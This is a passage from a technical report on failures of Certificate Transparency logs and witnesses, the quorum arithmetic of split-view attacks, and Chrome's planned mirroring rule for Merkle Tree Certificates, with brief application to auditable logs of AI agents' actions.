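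Chrome continued to count CT2's SCTs dated up to the start of 4 May, about a day after the break-in. On the mailing list, Corey Bonnell asked why. O'Brien replied that the date is used only to check whether a CA had followed the rules when it issued a certificate. An earlier cut-off would have penalized CAs and websites without protecting any users.

### The log that came back for two hours

DigiCert shut down its oldest log, CT1, on 4 January 2022. Six days later, *Retiring DigiCert Log Server (aka "CT1") in Chrome* (O'Brien, 2022) announced that Chrome would retire the log on 24 January. The log reappeared just after midnight UTC on 11 January for a little over two hours because DigiCert's staff had restarted it to look something up.

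The restarted log processed its old queue and published a new checkpoint with 1,780 more certificates than the last one, all dated 4 January. For a week, browsers had been accepting CT1's SCTs for certificates that no monitor could read. DigiCert put the log back online so that monitors could catch up. The public search site crt.sh at first couldn't connect because the log's own web certificate had expired, but it eventually retrieved everything. Google's mirror never retrieved the missing records.

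Ayer pointed out how an attacker could use such a gap:

1. Chrome has already retired log A because someone stole its key.
2. Log B, which belongs to another operator, announces a shutdown date.
3. Just before B goes offline, the attacker submits a fraudulent certificate and obtains an SCT. No monitor has time to read the record.
4. The attacker shows browsers the certificate with B's genuine SCT and a forged one from A. Until Chrome retires B, the certificate meets both conditions.

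In January 2022, Chrome still required one SCT from a Google-run log, which would have stopped this attack. Chrome was about to drop that rule, and Apple had no such rule.

A milder version of the problem occurred in January 2026. In *Sunsetting Tuscolo2025h2*, Valsorda (2026) announced each step of closing a shard whose certificates had expired. He published an archive and then took the shard offline while Chrome still listed it as usable. Ayer objected within the hour, because monitors that try to follow every listed log would raise false alarms and their owners might learn to ignore them. Valsorda's team restored read access the same day. He had recorded 100% uptime and given a week's notice, so even a careful operator can close a log too early if nobody has agreed on the date. The Chrome team said it was working on automatic retirement a week after a shard's certificates expire.

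### DigiCert's overloaded databases

In the spring of 2025 DigiCert had four large logs, each with shards for that year's certificates. Yeti and Nessie used its own software, while Wyvern and Sphinx used Trillian, Google's older log software. Around 19 March, someone began copying huge numbers of existing certificates into them. Such requests tripled at Nessie and rose twelvefold at Wyvern, which had no rate limit. Nessie's disks were set to handle 10,000 operations a second, but the load required at least 20,000.

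*DigiCert working to address log issues* (Blevins, 2025) gives DigiCert's own account of the response. Google wrote on 17 March that the logs were missing their deadlines. The engineers on duty checked the next day and saw no major problem. They spent the following week restarting servers that kept crashing. Alerts about Nessie arrived from 20 March, but nobody acted on them until the 31st. DigiCert blamed alert fatigue, gaps in training and unclear ownership.

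Three shards were retired as a result. Nessie2025 had lost certificates, and DigiCert recommended retiring it. Chrome retired the other two from 14 April, as DeBlasio (2025) announced in *Retiring DigiCert Wyvern2025h1 and Sphinx2025h1 in Chrome*. They had stopped accepting public certificates days earlier, but Chrome was still finding many valid SCTs for certificates that the logs hadn't included.

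Yeti2025 lasted a little longer. It held 1.25 billion records, and DigiCert had never tested the software beyond a billion. Blevins (2025) reported in *DigiCert Yeti2025 issues* that at the end of April, monitors downloading the log put so much load on the database that the log couldn't add new certificates. DigiCert stopped submissions, added twelve database servers and reopened on 2 May. In July, Ibarra Lopez (2025) announced in *Retiring Digicert Yeti 2025 log in Chrome* that the log had "encountered unrecoverable errors" and would be retired too.

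After the March failures, the Chrome team advised every operator to stop accepting certificates as soon as a log malfunctions. A log closed to new certificates does little harm, because CAs can use another one. DigiCert agreed to add this to its procedures. But in September, *Wyvern 2025h2 and Sphinx 2025h2 get-entries outage* (Ayer, 2025) reported that two more DigiCert shards had refused most readers for at least a day while still accepting submissions. They had issued tens of millions of SCTs for certificates that monitors couldn't see. Faster disks would have helped in March, but by September DigiCert's main problem seems to have been that its procedures weren't being followed.

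### Failures in the newer software

The newer logs store plain files and include certificates almost immediately, which removes the two largest causes in Ayer's count, but they can still fail. Cloudflare launched a log called Raio in July 2025, and Valenta (2025), in *Cloudflare Raio and Nimbus2027 log shards*, explains how one of its shards was ruined within two days. After a code change, the log kept running as normal even if it failed to write some files and then failed to reload its state. Two brief storage faults triggered this bug, and part of the log was permanently lost. Cloudflare's monitor recorded the missing files 47 minutes later but sent no alert, and Ayer noticed the problem the next day. Chrome hadn't yet accepted the shard, so Cloudflare replaced it.

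IPng Networks lost a shard the same way. Its halloumi2026h2, a log for certificates that expire in 2026, took in wrong data at two records because of a bug in TesseraCT, Google's new log software. IPng retired the log on 8 September 2025, about two weeks after it opened and before any of IPng's logs were on the browsers' lists (van Pelt, 2025, *Retire halloumi2026h2*).

Another Halloumi shard had problems in March 2026 but survived. *halloumi2026h1 issue* (van Pelt, 2026) reports that the database that screens out duplicate submissions stopped working, and overnight the Halloumi logs returned about 21 million server errors and about as many successful replies. After a reboot, the part of the system that serves readers started before the part that signs, so some shards briefly served an old checkpoint. The database recovered on its own a day and a half after the trouble began, for reasons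 nobody could explain.

### How Chrome judges a log

Chrome's engineers monitor every log on their list. *How Chrome Monitors CT Logs* (Acer, 2025) gives the standard as 99% availability and 100% correctness, which means consistent contents, valid proofs and no missed deadlines. *New availability requirements for logs trusted by Chrome* (Ibarra Lopez, 2023) applied the 99% to nearly every type of request separately, over 90 days, so reliability in accepting certificates can't offset failures in serving readers. Google Chrome's *Certificate Transparency Log Policy* also requires the newer kind of log to include a certificate within one minute.

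Google Chrome places each log in one of six states:

| State | Meaning | Do SCTs inside certificates count? |
|---|---|---|
| Pending | Applying and under test | No |
| Qualified | Accepted, but some copies of Chrome don't know it yet | Yes |
| Usable | Every copy that enforces CT knows it | Yes |
| ReadOnly | Running, but closed to new certificates | Yes |
| Retired | Failed or shut down | Those from before retirement, alongside one from a live log |
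| Rejected | Failed its test, or all its certificates have expired | No |

A new log takes around 100 days to get through testing and reach users, so an operator can't quickly replace one that fails.

Chrome treats serious log failures as deliberate because it cannot tell whether they were. A company that wanted to hide a certificate could blame a failed backup and offer evidence much like Venafi's. StartCom was less forthcoming than Venafi. O'Brien (2018) found in *Upcoming CT Log Removal* that StartCom's log had failed to include numerous certificates and that someone appeared to have added them months later without telling anyone. Chrome removed both logs. This seems harsh on Venafi, but sparing honest operators would require Chrome to judge their honesty, which transparency logs are meant to make unnecessary.

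In practice, Chrome uses some judgement. It kept all five logs in Ayer's count whose only failure was a missed deadline, but it removed a log belonging to the CA WoSign that had left out at least 18 certificates. O'Brien's notice also criticised WoSign's vague response. Chrome can also remove a log solely for being offline too often. In April 2016, *Upcoming CT Log Removal* (Sleevi, 2016) announced the removal of Certly.IO's log because its uptime had fallen below 99%. In October 2025, *Update to Chrome's CT Log Policy* (DeBlasio, 2025) announced new guidance on how the Chrome team assesses an incident's severity. The policy still lets Chrome remove any log at any time and for any reason.

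In May 2026, Ayer and a log operator disagreed about what counts as proof of a violation. Ayer had found records in the operator's pending log whose dates implied a missed deadline. The operator said it had broken no promise because it had never sent out the SCTs for those records. In *MMD Violations in Absence of SCT Signature* (2026), Ayer replied that the operator had vouched for the SCTs by signing a tree that contained the records. If outsiders had to produce the SCTs to prove a violation, an operator could secretly backdate SCTs for a CA that Chrome had stopped trusting from a certain date. Ayer thought the lapse was too small to keep the log out, but he didn't want the operator's word to settle the matter.

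### How a witness can fail

In 11 of the 23 log failures Ayer lists, a log promised to include a certificate but did so late or never. Witnesses don't make such promises, and they store too little data to outgrow a database the way Yeti2025 did. If a cosmic ray flipped a bit in a root hash stored by a witness, the witness would reject every later checkpoint from that log. This would be a nuisance but wouldn't help anyone cheat.

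Lost state is more dangerous. If a witness's disk fails and its operator restarts it with an empty database and the same signing key, it will treat every log as new. A log owner waiting to change a record could do it then.

Restoring a witness from a backup causes almost the same problem, though it looks safer. Suppose a witness is backed up at midnight, when a log holds four records, and cosigns the log at size 6 the next day. Its disk then fails, and the operator restores the midnight copy. The log's owner can now submit a different fifth and sixth record. The witness checks them against $R_4$, finds them consistent and signs. Both versions of the log now have a valid cosignature from an honest witness, and the witness's operator may not know that anything went wrong.

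This is the same accident Venafi had, except that it happens to the witness instead of the log. An honest log's server could notice it, because the witness would report 4 as the last size it signed when the server expected 6. Most servers would presumably just send a proof from size 4 and carry on. The safest response is for the witness operator to replace its key after any loss of data, although every trust policy that names the old key would then need changing.

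Reusing a key has the same effect, even without an accident. In 2016 the Spanish CA Izenpe used one key for its production log and a test log, and outsiders saw two conflicting trees signed with that key. The log was removed (Sleevi, 2016). Similarly, two copies of a witness that share a key but not a database could each sign a different history. Google's staging witness avoids this by having its servers in several regions share one database. Even a unique key can be set up wrongly. *Sabre CT Log Issued Invalid SCTs* (Ristić, 2023) reports that the Sabre log gave out invalid SCTs for almost a day after an upgrade before anyone noticed. If a witness had that fault, users' software would reject its cosignatures, so they would effectively be missing.

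A stolen witness key is less useful to a thief than a stolen log key. The thief can cosign any checkpoint and put any date on it, but users' software also requires the log's own signature, so the theft matters only if the log's owner is dishonest or the log's key has been stolen too. IPng replaces its witnesses' keys every year, which limits how long a stolen key is useful, provided users' software stops accepting the old one.

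If an operator abandons a witness, no records are lost, and the witness can resume months later from its last stored checkpoint. CT1's restart, by contrast, was a problem because the log held certificates that nobody else had. The risk is that nobody notices an abandoned witness. Valsorda's key directory needs two of three cosignatures, so its users would see no difference if one witness stopped. If another then failed, the directory couldn't publish any checkpoint that they would accept.

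Outsiders would also find it much harder to detect a faulty witness than a faulty log. Ayer could find errors in Yeti2022 and Raio because anyone can download a log's records and recalculate the hashes, but a witness has no such public records. Geomys's monitor can show that a witness is up, but only someone who holds two contradictory checkpoints cosigned by the same witness can show that it has violated its commitment, so a witness could fail badly without damaging its reputation.

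The main protection for websites is that a CA can put a certificate in two logs run by different companies, so one log can fail without harm. AI agents have no equivalent, because a provider's log of its own agents' actions is usually the only one. If a flipped bit damages that log, extra witnesses don't help, because they would all have cosigned the damaged tree. The provider would have to start a new log and explain why the old one no longer verifies. Ayer could confirm DigiCert's explanation because the certificate was public, but an outsider who isn't allowed to read the agent's records would have to trust the provider's.

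## How many witnesses must collude to hide a false history

Extra witnesses help against a split view, but often less than you might expect from their number. If users' software accepts any three cosignatures out of ten, a log's owner can show two people different histories even when all ten witnesses are honest. Whether the owner can do this depends on the number of witnesses (*n*), the quorum that a user's software requires (*k*), and the number of witnesses that collude with the owner (*f*).

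A witness counts towards *f* if it will sign two conflicting checkpoints for any reason. A stolen key or a database restored from an old backup has the same effect as a bribe, so "collude" is a slightly unfair word here.

### Splitting the honest witnesses

Suppose the customer and the regulator each demand *k* cosignatures from the provider with two versions of its fifth record. Colluding witnesses sign both versions. An honest witness signs only the version it receives first, but the provider can send the true record to some honest witnesses and the false one to the rest.

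The $n-f$ honest witnesses supply one signature each and the $f$ colluders supply two, which makes $n+f$ signatures in all. The provider needs $2k$, so the split view works when

$$n + f \ge 2k, \quad \text{that is,} \quad f \ge 2k - n$$

If $2k - n$ is zero or negative, the provider needs no accomplice.

With ten witnesses and a quorum of seven, the provider needs four colluders to get two conflicting versions of the log signed. The colluders sign both versions, and the provider sends each version to three of the six honest witnesses, so each version gets seven signatures. With only three colluders, the seven honest witnesses can't be split evenly, so one version gets at most six signatures.

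Meiklejohn and colleagues prove the same result from the other direction. If $2k > n+f$, any two quorums share at least $f+1$ witnesses. At least one of those is honest, and an honest witness doesn't sign two conflicting histories.

A high quorum makes the log easier to stop. If $k$ of $n$ witnesses must cosign each checkpoint, the log can't collect enough cosignatures for its next one once more than $n-k$ witnesses are offline. Sigsum's submission tool, for example, keeps polling the log until it has enough cosignatures to satisfy the quorum. People can still check older proofs, which already contain the cosignatures they need.

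| Quorum | Colluders needed for a split view | Witnesses that can be offline |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 of 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 of 8 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 of 10 | 0 | 7 |
| 7 of 10 | 4 | 3 |
| 10 of 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 8 of 15 | 1 | 7 |

Raising the quorum by one means the attacker needs two more colluders, while the log can tolerate one fewer outage. A larger quorum is therefore worthwhile until outages become common. If ten witnesses are each up 95% of the time and fail independently, all ten are up together only about 60% of the time, and a log that needed all of them would have to wait the rest of the time.

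If only a bare majority of an odd number of witnesses must sign, one colluding witness is enough to make a split view possible, however many witnesses there are. If each witness has a 5% chance of being corrupt, the chance that at least one is corrupt is about 14% with three witnesses and 54% with fifteen. Adding witnesses while still requiring only a bare majority therefore makes a split view easier.

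In January 2025, Dahlberg (2025) suggested a quorum of 8 of 15 for a Sigsum log witnessed by the fifteen ArmoredWitness devices. Niels Möller, who works on Sigsum at Glasklar Teknik, replied on the Sigsum mailing list that an attacker would need to compromise only the log and one device. Seven honest devices would sign each history and the compromised device would sign both, giving each history eight signatures. He still thought the policy was a reasonable start, because he expected that an attacker who could compromise one device could compromise them all.

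### The rule of three f plus one

Research on distributed systems has a standard rule that a group needs $n = 3f+1$ members to withstand $f$ dishonest ones. It follows from the two limits above. Colluding witnesses can sign two histories, or they can refuse to sign anything and stop the log. To withstand both, a policy needs

$$2k - n > f \quad \text{and} \quad n - k \ge f$$

The second condition means $k$ can be at most $n-f$. Substituting this into the first gives $n > 3f$, so the smallest group has $3f+1$ witnesses and a quorum of $2f+1$. With three dishonest witnesses, the group needs 10 members and a quorum of 7. Syta and colleagues apply the same rule to much larger groups, in which more than 3,000 witnesses could withstand about 1,000 colluders.

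Möller derives the rule slightly differently. He assumes that only just enough witnesses are honest to form a quorum, and finds that this prevents a split view only if $k$ is more than two thirds of $n$. With three or fewer witnesses, the quorum must include all of them, so a log needs at least four to tolerate losing one. For larger groups, his minimums include 3 of 4, 5 of 7, 6 of 8 and 7 of 10.

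He uses 5 of 8 to show how a policy can mislead. It tolerates only one dishonest witness, though it may seem to tolerate three because five honest witnesses would remain to meet the quorum of five. With three colluders, the log can show one history to two of the honest witnesses and another to the other three. The colluders sign both, so the histories get five and six signatures and both meet the quorum.

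Meiklejohn and colleagues show that with $3f+1$ witnesses, the rule also requires every honest witness to be online all the time, because the colluders may stop responding, and the log then needs all the others. They considered this unrealistic, so their simulations assumed fewer colluders.

With a quarter of the witnesses dishonest and the rest online at least 90% of the time, users' software had to request each log's 16 latest checkpoints to have a 50% chance of finding one signed by a quorum. With an eighth dishonest and 99% uptime, four checkpoints were enough. Today the log collects the signatures, but it still has to wait when witnesses are unavailable.

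### The key directory's two of three

Valsorda's key directory accepts any two signatures from Google, Mullvad and Geomys, so the log's owner needs only one colluding witness to show different users different histories. Geomys owns the log and runs one of the witnesses, so it could do this alone. It could cosign one history with Google's witness and another with Mullvad's, even if both of those witnesses behaved correctly.

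Nothing suggests that Geomys would do this, but a log owner's own witness gives no protection against the owner, and here it does harm. If the directory dropped that witness and required both remaining signatures, Geomys would have to corrupt both Google's and Mullvad's witnesses, but an outage at either one would stop the log. Adding a third outside witness and requiring three signatures out of four would be a fair compromise. Geomys would then need two outside accomplices, and the log could still run with any one witness offline.

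Two-of-three policies are popular for their reliability, and a comment in one of the test policies that Rudberg reproduces gives that reason. A poster by Möller shows another two-of-three policy beside a threat model in which the attacker controls the log and "a few (not too many)" of the witnesses. According to his table, that policy can't withstand even one attacker-controlled witness unless monitors use a stricter policy than users.

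### Stricter monitors

Dahlberg's answer to the objection about 8 of 15 was that he had been proposing a policy for users, and that a monitor given the same policy should behave differently. Suppose monitors demand *m* cosignatures before they accept a checkpoint. To hide a record from them, the provider needs *k* signatures on the history it shows the user and *m* on the one it shows the monitors. It still has only $n+f$ to spend, so monitors are sure to detect the attack when

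$$k + m > n + f$$

If monitors require all *n* signatures, this becomes $k > f$, and the attacker needs *k* colluders. Every honest witness must sign the monitors' history, so only colluders can sign the user's.

| Users' quorum | Colluders needed if monitors demand the same | Colluders needed if monitors demand all |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 of 10 | 0 | 3 |
| 7 of 10 | 4 | 7 |
| 8 of 15 | 1 | 8 |

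People usually have the right-hand column in mind when they describe witnessing. Valsorda writes that users are safe from a split view "unless a quorum of witnesses is colluding with the log". According to an early Sigsum design, nobody can trick a user without controlling more than a threshold of witnesses. *Transparency Log Cosignatures* says that checking a quorum can prevent split views, but doesn't specify the quorum's size. The claim that a quorum must collude is correct if monitors collect every witness's signature. If monitors apply the same 7-of-10 policy as users, four colluding witnesses are enough to create a split view, rather than seven.

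Valsorda acknowledges this in the same article, warning that with a quorum of 3 of 10, monitors must regularly receive cosignatures from at least eight operators. By the formula, eight is enough only if all ten operators are honest, since $3 + 8$ is one more than ten. A single colluder could join two honest witnesses in signing the user's history and the other seven in signing the monitors'. Monitors need nine cosignatures to withstand one colluder and all ten to withstand two. His published monitoring command appears to use the directory's ordinary two-of-three policy, so anyone relying on it gets the weaker protection.

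Strict monitors also protect users from being shown different histories. If two users see different histories, at least one of those histories must differ from the monitors' history. Meiklejohn and colleagues prove a version of this for mirrors. If several users and an honest mirror rely on the same witnesses and the same safe quorum, the log can't show the users different histories either.

If the users' quorum is high enough, a false history never gets the signatures it needs. Monitors detect a false history only after it has been signed, when the user may already have accepted it. At a quorum of 3 of 10, even with honest witnesses, monitors would see that three of the ten signatures were missing, which looks just like an ordinary outage.

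Waiting helps monitors distinguish a witness that has been offline from one that has signed the other history. The offline witness will sign the log's latest checkpoint when it returns, which also covers everything before it, while the other witness will never sign this history. So monitors can demand all ten signatures, perhaps once a day, without holding up publication.

To prove misconduct, a monitor would also need the conflicting checkpoint, which the honest witness should have stored. The unfinished part of the *Transparency Log Witness Protocol* describes one possibility, in which logs fetch extra cosignatures in the background and pass them to monitors. Some logs may not be able to do this, and monitors would then have to contact witnesses directly, which could make witnesses more expensive to run.

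A single witness could undermine this arrangement by never signing. If monitors start to ignore that witness and accept $n-1$ signatures, the attacker needs one fewer colluder.

### Rewriting a record later

In the scenario so far, the provider planned its two histories in advance. It might instead log the truth, collect cosignatures and then, a month later, want to change the record.

Suppose all ten witnesses have signed the true fifth record. The honest ones will refuse to sign any replacement, so only colluders will sign a false version. With a quorum of 7 of 10, the provider now needs seven colluders, whereas four would have been enough at the start.

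This holds only if the log sent the true record to all ten witnesses. If it stopped at seven signatures, the other three witnesses have never seen the true record and would honestly sign the false one, so four colluders are again enough. Tessera, the log software that Valsorda used, contacts all the witnesses in parallel and returns the checkpoint once it has a quorum. A provider could contact fewer witnesses without users noticing, but monitors who insist on every signature would notice.

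Users' lists of witnesses also have to match. If two users each require signatures from seven of their ten witnesses, but only five witnesses appear on both lists, the provider can show them different histories without any witness colluding. It needs fourteen signatures, and the two lists contain fifteen witnesses altogether. Since Sigsum's released policies never change, people with old and new ones will be using the same logs for years. Meiklejohn and colleagues left the problem of changing witness sets to future research. Until someone solves it, each new list should probably keep most of the witnesses from the old one.

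### Why independence matters more than number

All these sums treat the colluders as a given number. How likely that number is depends mostly on whether the witnesses fail separately.

Suppose each of ten witnesses has a 5% chance of being corrupt, independently of the others. A quorum of seven fails if four or more are corrupt, and the chance of that is about 0.1%. Now let one company own several of the ten, so that those witnesses are all honest or all corrupt together:

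| Witnesses with the same owner | Chance that four or more are corrupt |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 0.3% |
| 3 | 1.5% |
| 4 | 5% |

The 5% figure is invented, and nobody has the data to replace it, but the pattern depends little on it. When one owner runs four witnesses, the policy is about as trustworthy as that owner, and the other six witnesses add little protection.

Adding witnesses doesn't help if one company still owns the same share of them. With twenty witnesses and a quorum of fourteen, eight must collude. The chance of that is about three in a million if the witnesses are independent, but it is 5% again if one company owns eight of them.

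Möller thought the easiest attack on the ArmoredWitness network would probably be through the devices' software updates, which could reach all fifteen at once. Requiring twelve signatures instead of eight would give users no more protection against that attack. Sigsum's three production witnesses may have a milder form of this problem because they share a parent company.

Some arrangements have only one owner by design. Coproduct's *Split-Trust*, the documentation for a set of logging tools, describes how to run one's own witnesses on separate clouds, and presents other organisations as a later addition. Using separate clouds is sensible protection against a cloud provider failing or a thief stealing one key, but it does not protect against the owner, who controls every witness.

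### Rival AI providers as witnesses

A policy that counted competing AI companies as separate witnesses to each other's agent logs could be wrong in several ways, even though their competition would make them look independent.

If four providers kept their witnesses on the same cloud, a dishonest administrator there might be able to copy all four signing keys, and one outage could take all four witnesses offline. Under a 7-of-10 policy, four copied keys are enough for a split view, and losing four witnesses is enough to stop the log. Shared hosting is the easiest weakness to fix, because a witness is small enough to run almost anywhere.

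A shared investor is less dangerous. It can't sign anything, and the staff who hold the keys might refuse an improper request or report it. An investor with a large stake in two providers could still press both to comply, so it seems unwise to treat those providers as fully separate.

Governments can put pressure on several companies at once. Syta and colleagues worried that a government might coerce a software company into signing a malicious update for particular users. If most of the witnesses are in one country, its courts or security services could order enough of them to sign a second history, and perhaps to keep quiet about it, even if the companies running them have no business ties.

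A common interest in limiting liability is harder to quantify. The 5% in the table is an average over all occasions, but witnesses matter most in the rare cases when a provider badly wants to hide something. If an agent has caused damage through a practice that all the providers share, the record could be evidence against each of them. They would then all be more tempted to help hide it at the same time, whatever their ordinary motives to collude or defect. A witness's past honest signatures, however many, would not show how it would behave in such a case.

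If the provider whose log is under scrutiny has its own witness on the list, the list's author should count that witness as a colluder from the start, as with Geomys.

### One vote per operator, and outsiders required

A policy can count signatures unequally. Syta and colleagues already allowed for trust weights and groups of witnesses. The Sigsum policy format, which Valsorda's tools also use, lets a policy's author group witnesses and set a quorum for each group.

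The simplest use is to give each owner one vote. If one company runs four of ten witnesses, the policy has seven voters instead of ten, and by Möller's table the quorum should be five. An attacker then needs three corrupt voters. If each has a 5% chance of being corrupt, the chance of that is about 0.4%, down from 5%, even though the policy counts fewer votes.

Such a rule needs careful wording. Valsorda describes a policy in which any one of an operator's witnesses can cast its vote, so that the operator can still vote if one machine fails. But if those witnesses have separate databases, a log can send one history to one witness and a different history to another. Both sign honestly, and the operator has voted for both histories without knowing it. If all ten operators worked this way, the log could show different users different histories without any colluders, even if the quorum required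 all ten votes.

An operator can avoid this by connecting its machines to one database, as Google does for its staging witness. Otherwise, the policy can require cosignatures from a majority of the operator's machines. Valsorda's advice that monitors receive *all* the cosignatures from at least eight operators also addresses the problem, because a monitor would then notice if one of an operator's machines hadn't signed.

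The same problem can arise when a policy combines groups of witnesses. *Policies and web-friendly format*, a Sigsum mailing list post on writing policies for websites, gives an example that requires two of three witnesses in one group and any one of three in another. When a policy requires every group, an attacker has to split each one, so the number of colluders needed is the sum across the groups. The first group needs one and the second needs none, so one colluder in the first group can defeat all six witnesses. The example only illustrates a file format, but a real policy could easily look like it.

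Requiring outsiders is the natural answer to a group of AI companies that might side with each other. Suppose six of ten witnesses belong to AI providers and four to outsiders, for instance an auditor, a university and two non-profits in different countries. Here are two ways to demand seven signatures:

| | Any 7 of the 10 | 4 of 6 providers and 3 of 4 outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Fewest colluders for a split view | 4 of any kind | 2 providers and 2 outsiders |
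| Can six providers do it alone? | Yes | No |
| Chance of enough colluders, if the providers act as one | 5% | 0.07% |
| Outages that stop the log | Any 4 | 3 providers or 2 outsiders |
| Time stopped, at 95% uptime each | 0.1% | 1.6% |

The percentages assume a 5% chance that the six providers are corrupted together and a separate 5% chance for each outsider. Each policy requires seven signatures, and hiding a false history takes at least four colluding witnesses. Under the grouped policy, at least two of them must be outsiders.

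Under the grouped policy, the log stops if two outsiders are down at the same time. A university or a small non-profit is less likely than an AI company to have an engineer on call at night. With seven outsiders and a quorum of five, the log could lose two of them and keep running, and an attacker would need three, but someone would have to find and pay for these outsiders.

A user can also require a signature from one particular witness. Meiklejohn and colleagues mention that Chrome might want one of the signatures to come from Google. A split view among users who share that requirement can then succeed only if the named witness colludes, but an outage at that witness stops the log for all of them. A bank that used several providers' agents could name its own witness, but that would not protect it from a split view between itself and a regulator that named a different one, unless both policies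 also had enough witnesses in common.

The opposite extreme is a quorum of one, where users need a signature from only one of several parties, as under Chrome's planned one-mirror rule for web certificates. A log can then show each party a different history, so users rely for protection on monitors that read every mirror.

Where there are too few outsiders for a quorum, one log can record another's checkpoints. Hof and Carle (2017), in *Software Distribution Transparency and Auditability*, proposed this for Debian Linux updates because it needs less cooperation between operators than other methods. The log's owner submits each new root hash as an ordinary record to a log run by someone else. If users' software requires proof that the second log contains the hash, two conflicting hashes for the same log size would both appear there, and a monitor could find them. To hide one, the second log's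 operator would also have to show different versions of its own log to different parties. An AI provider could submit its root hashes to any outside log that accepts them, and that log's operator wouldn't need to run a witness.

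## How browsers make competing certificate authorities mirror each other's logs

A well-chosen quorum only helps if enough independent parties are willing to sign. For web certificates, Google plans to make certificate authorities (CAs), the biggest users of logs, supply the signers. From 2027, it expects any CA that wants Chrome to accept Google's new kind of certificate to run a mirror that competing CAs can use. Google has been tightening Chrome's requirements for CAs for more than a decade, and the earlier requirements explain why it can impose this one.

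### From voluntary logging to a condition of trust

When CT began in 2013, a CA could ignore it and lose nothing. Chrome changed this in three steps, described in the documentation for Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome.

| Start | Certificates covered | What Chrome did to an unlogged one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2015 | Extended validation (EV), for which the CA checks the site owner's legal identity | Stopped displaying it as EV, without warning visitors |
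| 1 June 2016 | All new ones from Symantec, then a large CA | Rejected it |
| After 30 April 2018 | All new ones from every publicly trusted CA | Blocked the page with a full-page warning |

The first step put only a premium product at risk. The second applied to a single company, which had issued test certificates for Google's own domains without permission. Google had already treated a Chinese CA similarly. According to Fastly's *Improve CA ops visibility with Cert Transparency*, that CA had improperly issued certificates that could impersonate Google's sites. Google removed it from the trusted list and told it to adopt CT before it could be reconsidered. Google thus demanded logging from two companies that had misissued certificates before logging became a rule for everyone, and by 2018 virtually every public CA had committed to it.

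Chrome made no exception for site owners who wanted to keep their domain names out of the logs, because Chromium's developers concluded that attackers and dishonest CAs would use it to hide their certificates. The rule applied only to CAs that wanted the public's browsers to trust them, so a company with secret server names could still run a private CA for its own machines.

### The rule that one log must be Google's

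CT had few log operators in its early days, and several of them could have colluded to hide a certificate. So Chrome required one of each certificate's SCTs to come from a log that Google ran. This gave Google its own view of every certificate, but CAs couldn't issue usable certificates if all of Google's logs were down.

Ristić (2022), in *Chrome Removes “One Google Log” Requirement from Its CT Policy*, explains why Google could drop this requirement. In March 2021 Chrome began to deploy SCT auditing, which checks whether the certificates browsers encounter are in the logs whose operators promised to publish them. Auditing could expose a broken promise even if no Google log held the certificate. Chrome dropped the requirement for certificates issued from 15 April 2022.

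Ristić called the change a big step forward but warned that the system would need more operators to be resilient. CAs could now pick any two operators, but nobody had gained a new reason to become one. Chrome required every CA to use logs but did not require any CA to run one. New operators were slow to appear, and three years later Valsorda still found the list too short.

### How a Merkle Tree Certificate works

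Quantum computers created the chance to change that, because they may soon be able to forge today's digital signatures. A signature can now be as small as 64 bytes, but a replacement made with ML-DSA-44, a new standard method, takes 2,420. A certificate with one signature from its CA and two from logs would carry 7,260 bytes of signatures, which a browser would have to download whenever it opened a connection.

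Benjamin, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Merkle Tree Certificates*, a draft internet standard, save space by reversing the order of events. A CA today signs a certificate and then logs it. With a Merkle Tree Certificate (MTC), the CA issues the certificate by logging it:

1. The CA checks that the applicant controls the domain and adds a record to its own log.
2. It signs the log's new state, which covers every certificate added since the last signature.
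3. It sends the new records to mirrors or other outside parties for cosigning.
4. It gives the website a certificate made up of the record, a proof that the record is in the log, and the cosignatures.

A browser accepts this "standalone" certificate if the proof is correct and the cosignatures come from parties on its list. The draft lets each browser decide who is on the list and how many must sign.

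A second version has no signatures. From time to time, perhaps hourly, the CA's latest checkpoint becomes a "landmark". Google's servers check it and send its hashes to Chrome in the background, and a website then only has to prove that its record is under a hash the browser already has. This works only for browsers with recent updates and certificates old enough to be in a landmark, so websites still need standalone certificates.

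### Chrome's mirroring rule

*Welcome to mtcs@, and what we hope MTCs will look like* (DeBlasio, 2026) set out the Chrome team's policy in April. A standalone certificate will need two cosignatures, one from the CA that issued it and one from a mirror run by a different organisation. If the CA's servers fail, monitors can still read the records on the mirror. Google's servers will also check that other organisations have mirrored a log before accepting any landmark from it.

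The team wants CAs, "at least initially", to run mirrors that all other CAs can use, though anyone else may run one too. DeBlasio's reason is that log capacity had been a problem for years because "there are few incentives to operate a CT log". Sectigo once paid for part of a rival's log because it needed a second log to exist. Under the new policy, CAs will contribute even if they see no such need.

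In *Merkle Tree Certificates*, a talk to log builders, DeBlasio (2025) listed four other arrangements that Chrome had considered. In the last column below, we work out who would have to cooperate to get a certificate accepted without making it public.

| Option | Who would run mirrors | Parties needed to hide a certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Copy today's CT policy | Third parties; two must cosign | The CA and two mirrors |
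| Count the CA's own public log as one copy | Third parties; one must cosign | The CA and one mirror |
| Require Chrome's cosignature | No third-party mirrors needed | The CA and Google |
| Require cosignatures from browser makers' mirrors | Browser makers; one or two must cosign | The CA and one or two browser makers |

Chrome chose the second option. The third would have made the smallest certificates and wouldn't have required Google to recruit anyone. But it would have brought back the main weakness of the Google log rule, because a failure at Google could have stopped every CA from issuing standalone certificates for Chrome. Other browser makers would also have had to rely on Google's signature or add their own.

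### The test programme and the plan for 2027

*Chrome MTC Testing and Validation Trust Store* (Clements, 2026) announces a test open to any organisation that already runs a CA or a CT log that Chrome accepts. Each participant must provide a mirror that all the others can use. Chrome applies the real two-cosignature rule, but only on computers whose owners have switched the test on. Participants will need new keys for the real system.

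Google monitors the logs and mirrors against two uptime targets. Each must be available 99% of the time over 30 days, which allows 7.2 hours of downtime, and must not fall below 99.9% a day, or about 86 seconds of downtime, for more than three days in a row. A single outage of a few hours can therefore meet both targets, but a mirror that fails for two minutes a day on four consecutive days misses the second. Most of a mirror's checkpoints should also be within a few minutes of the CA's latest. During the test, an operator that misses a target may be notified but faces no other penalty.

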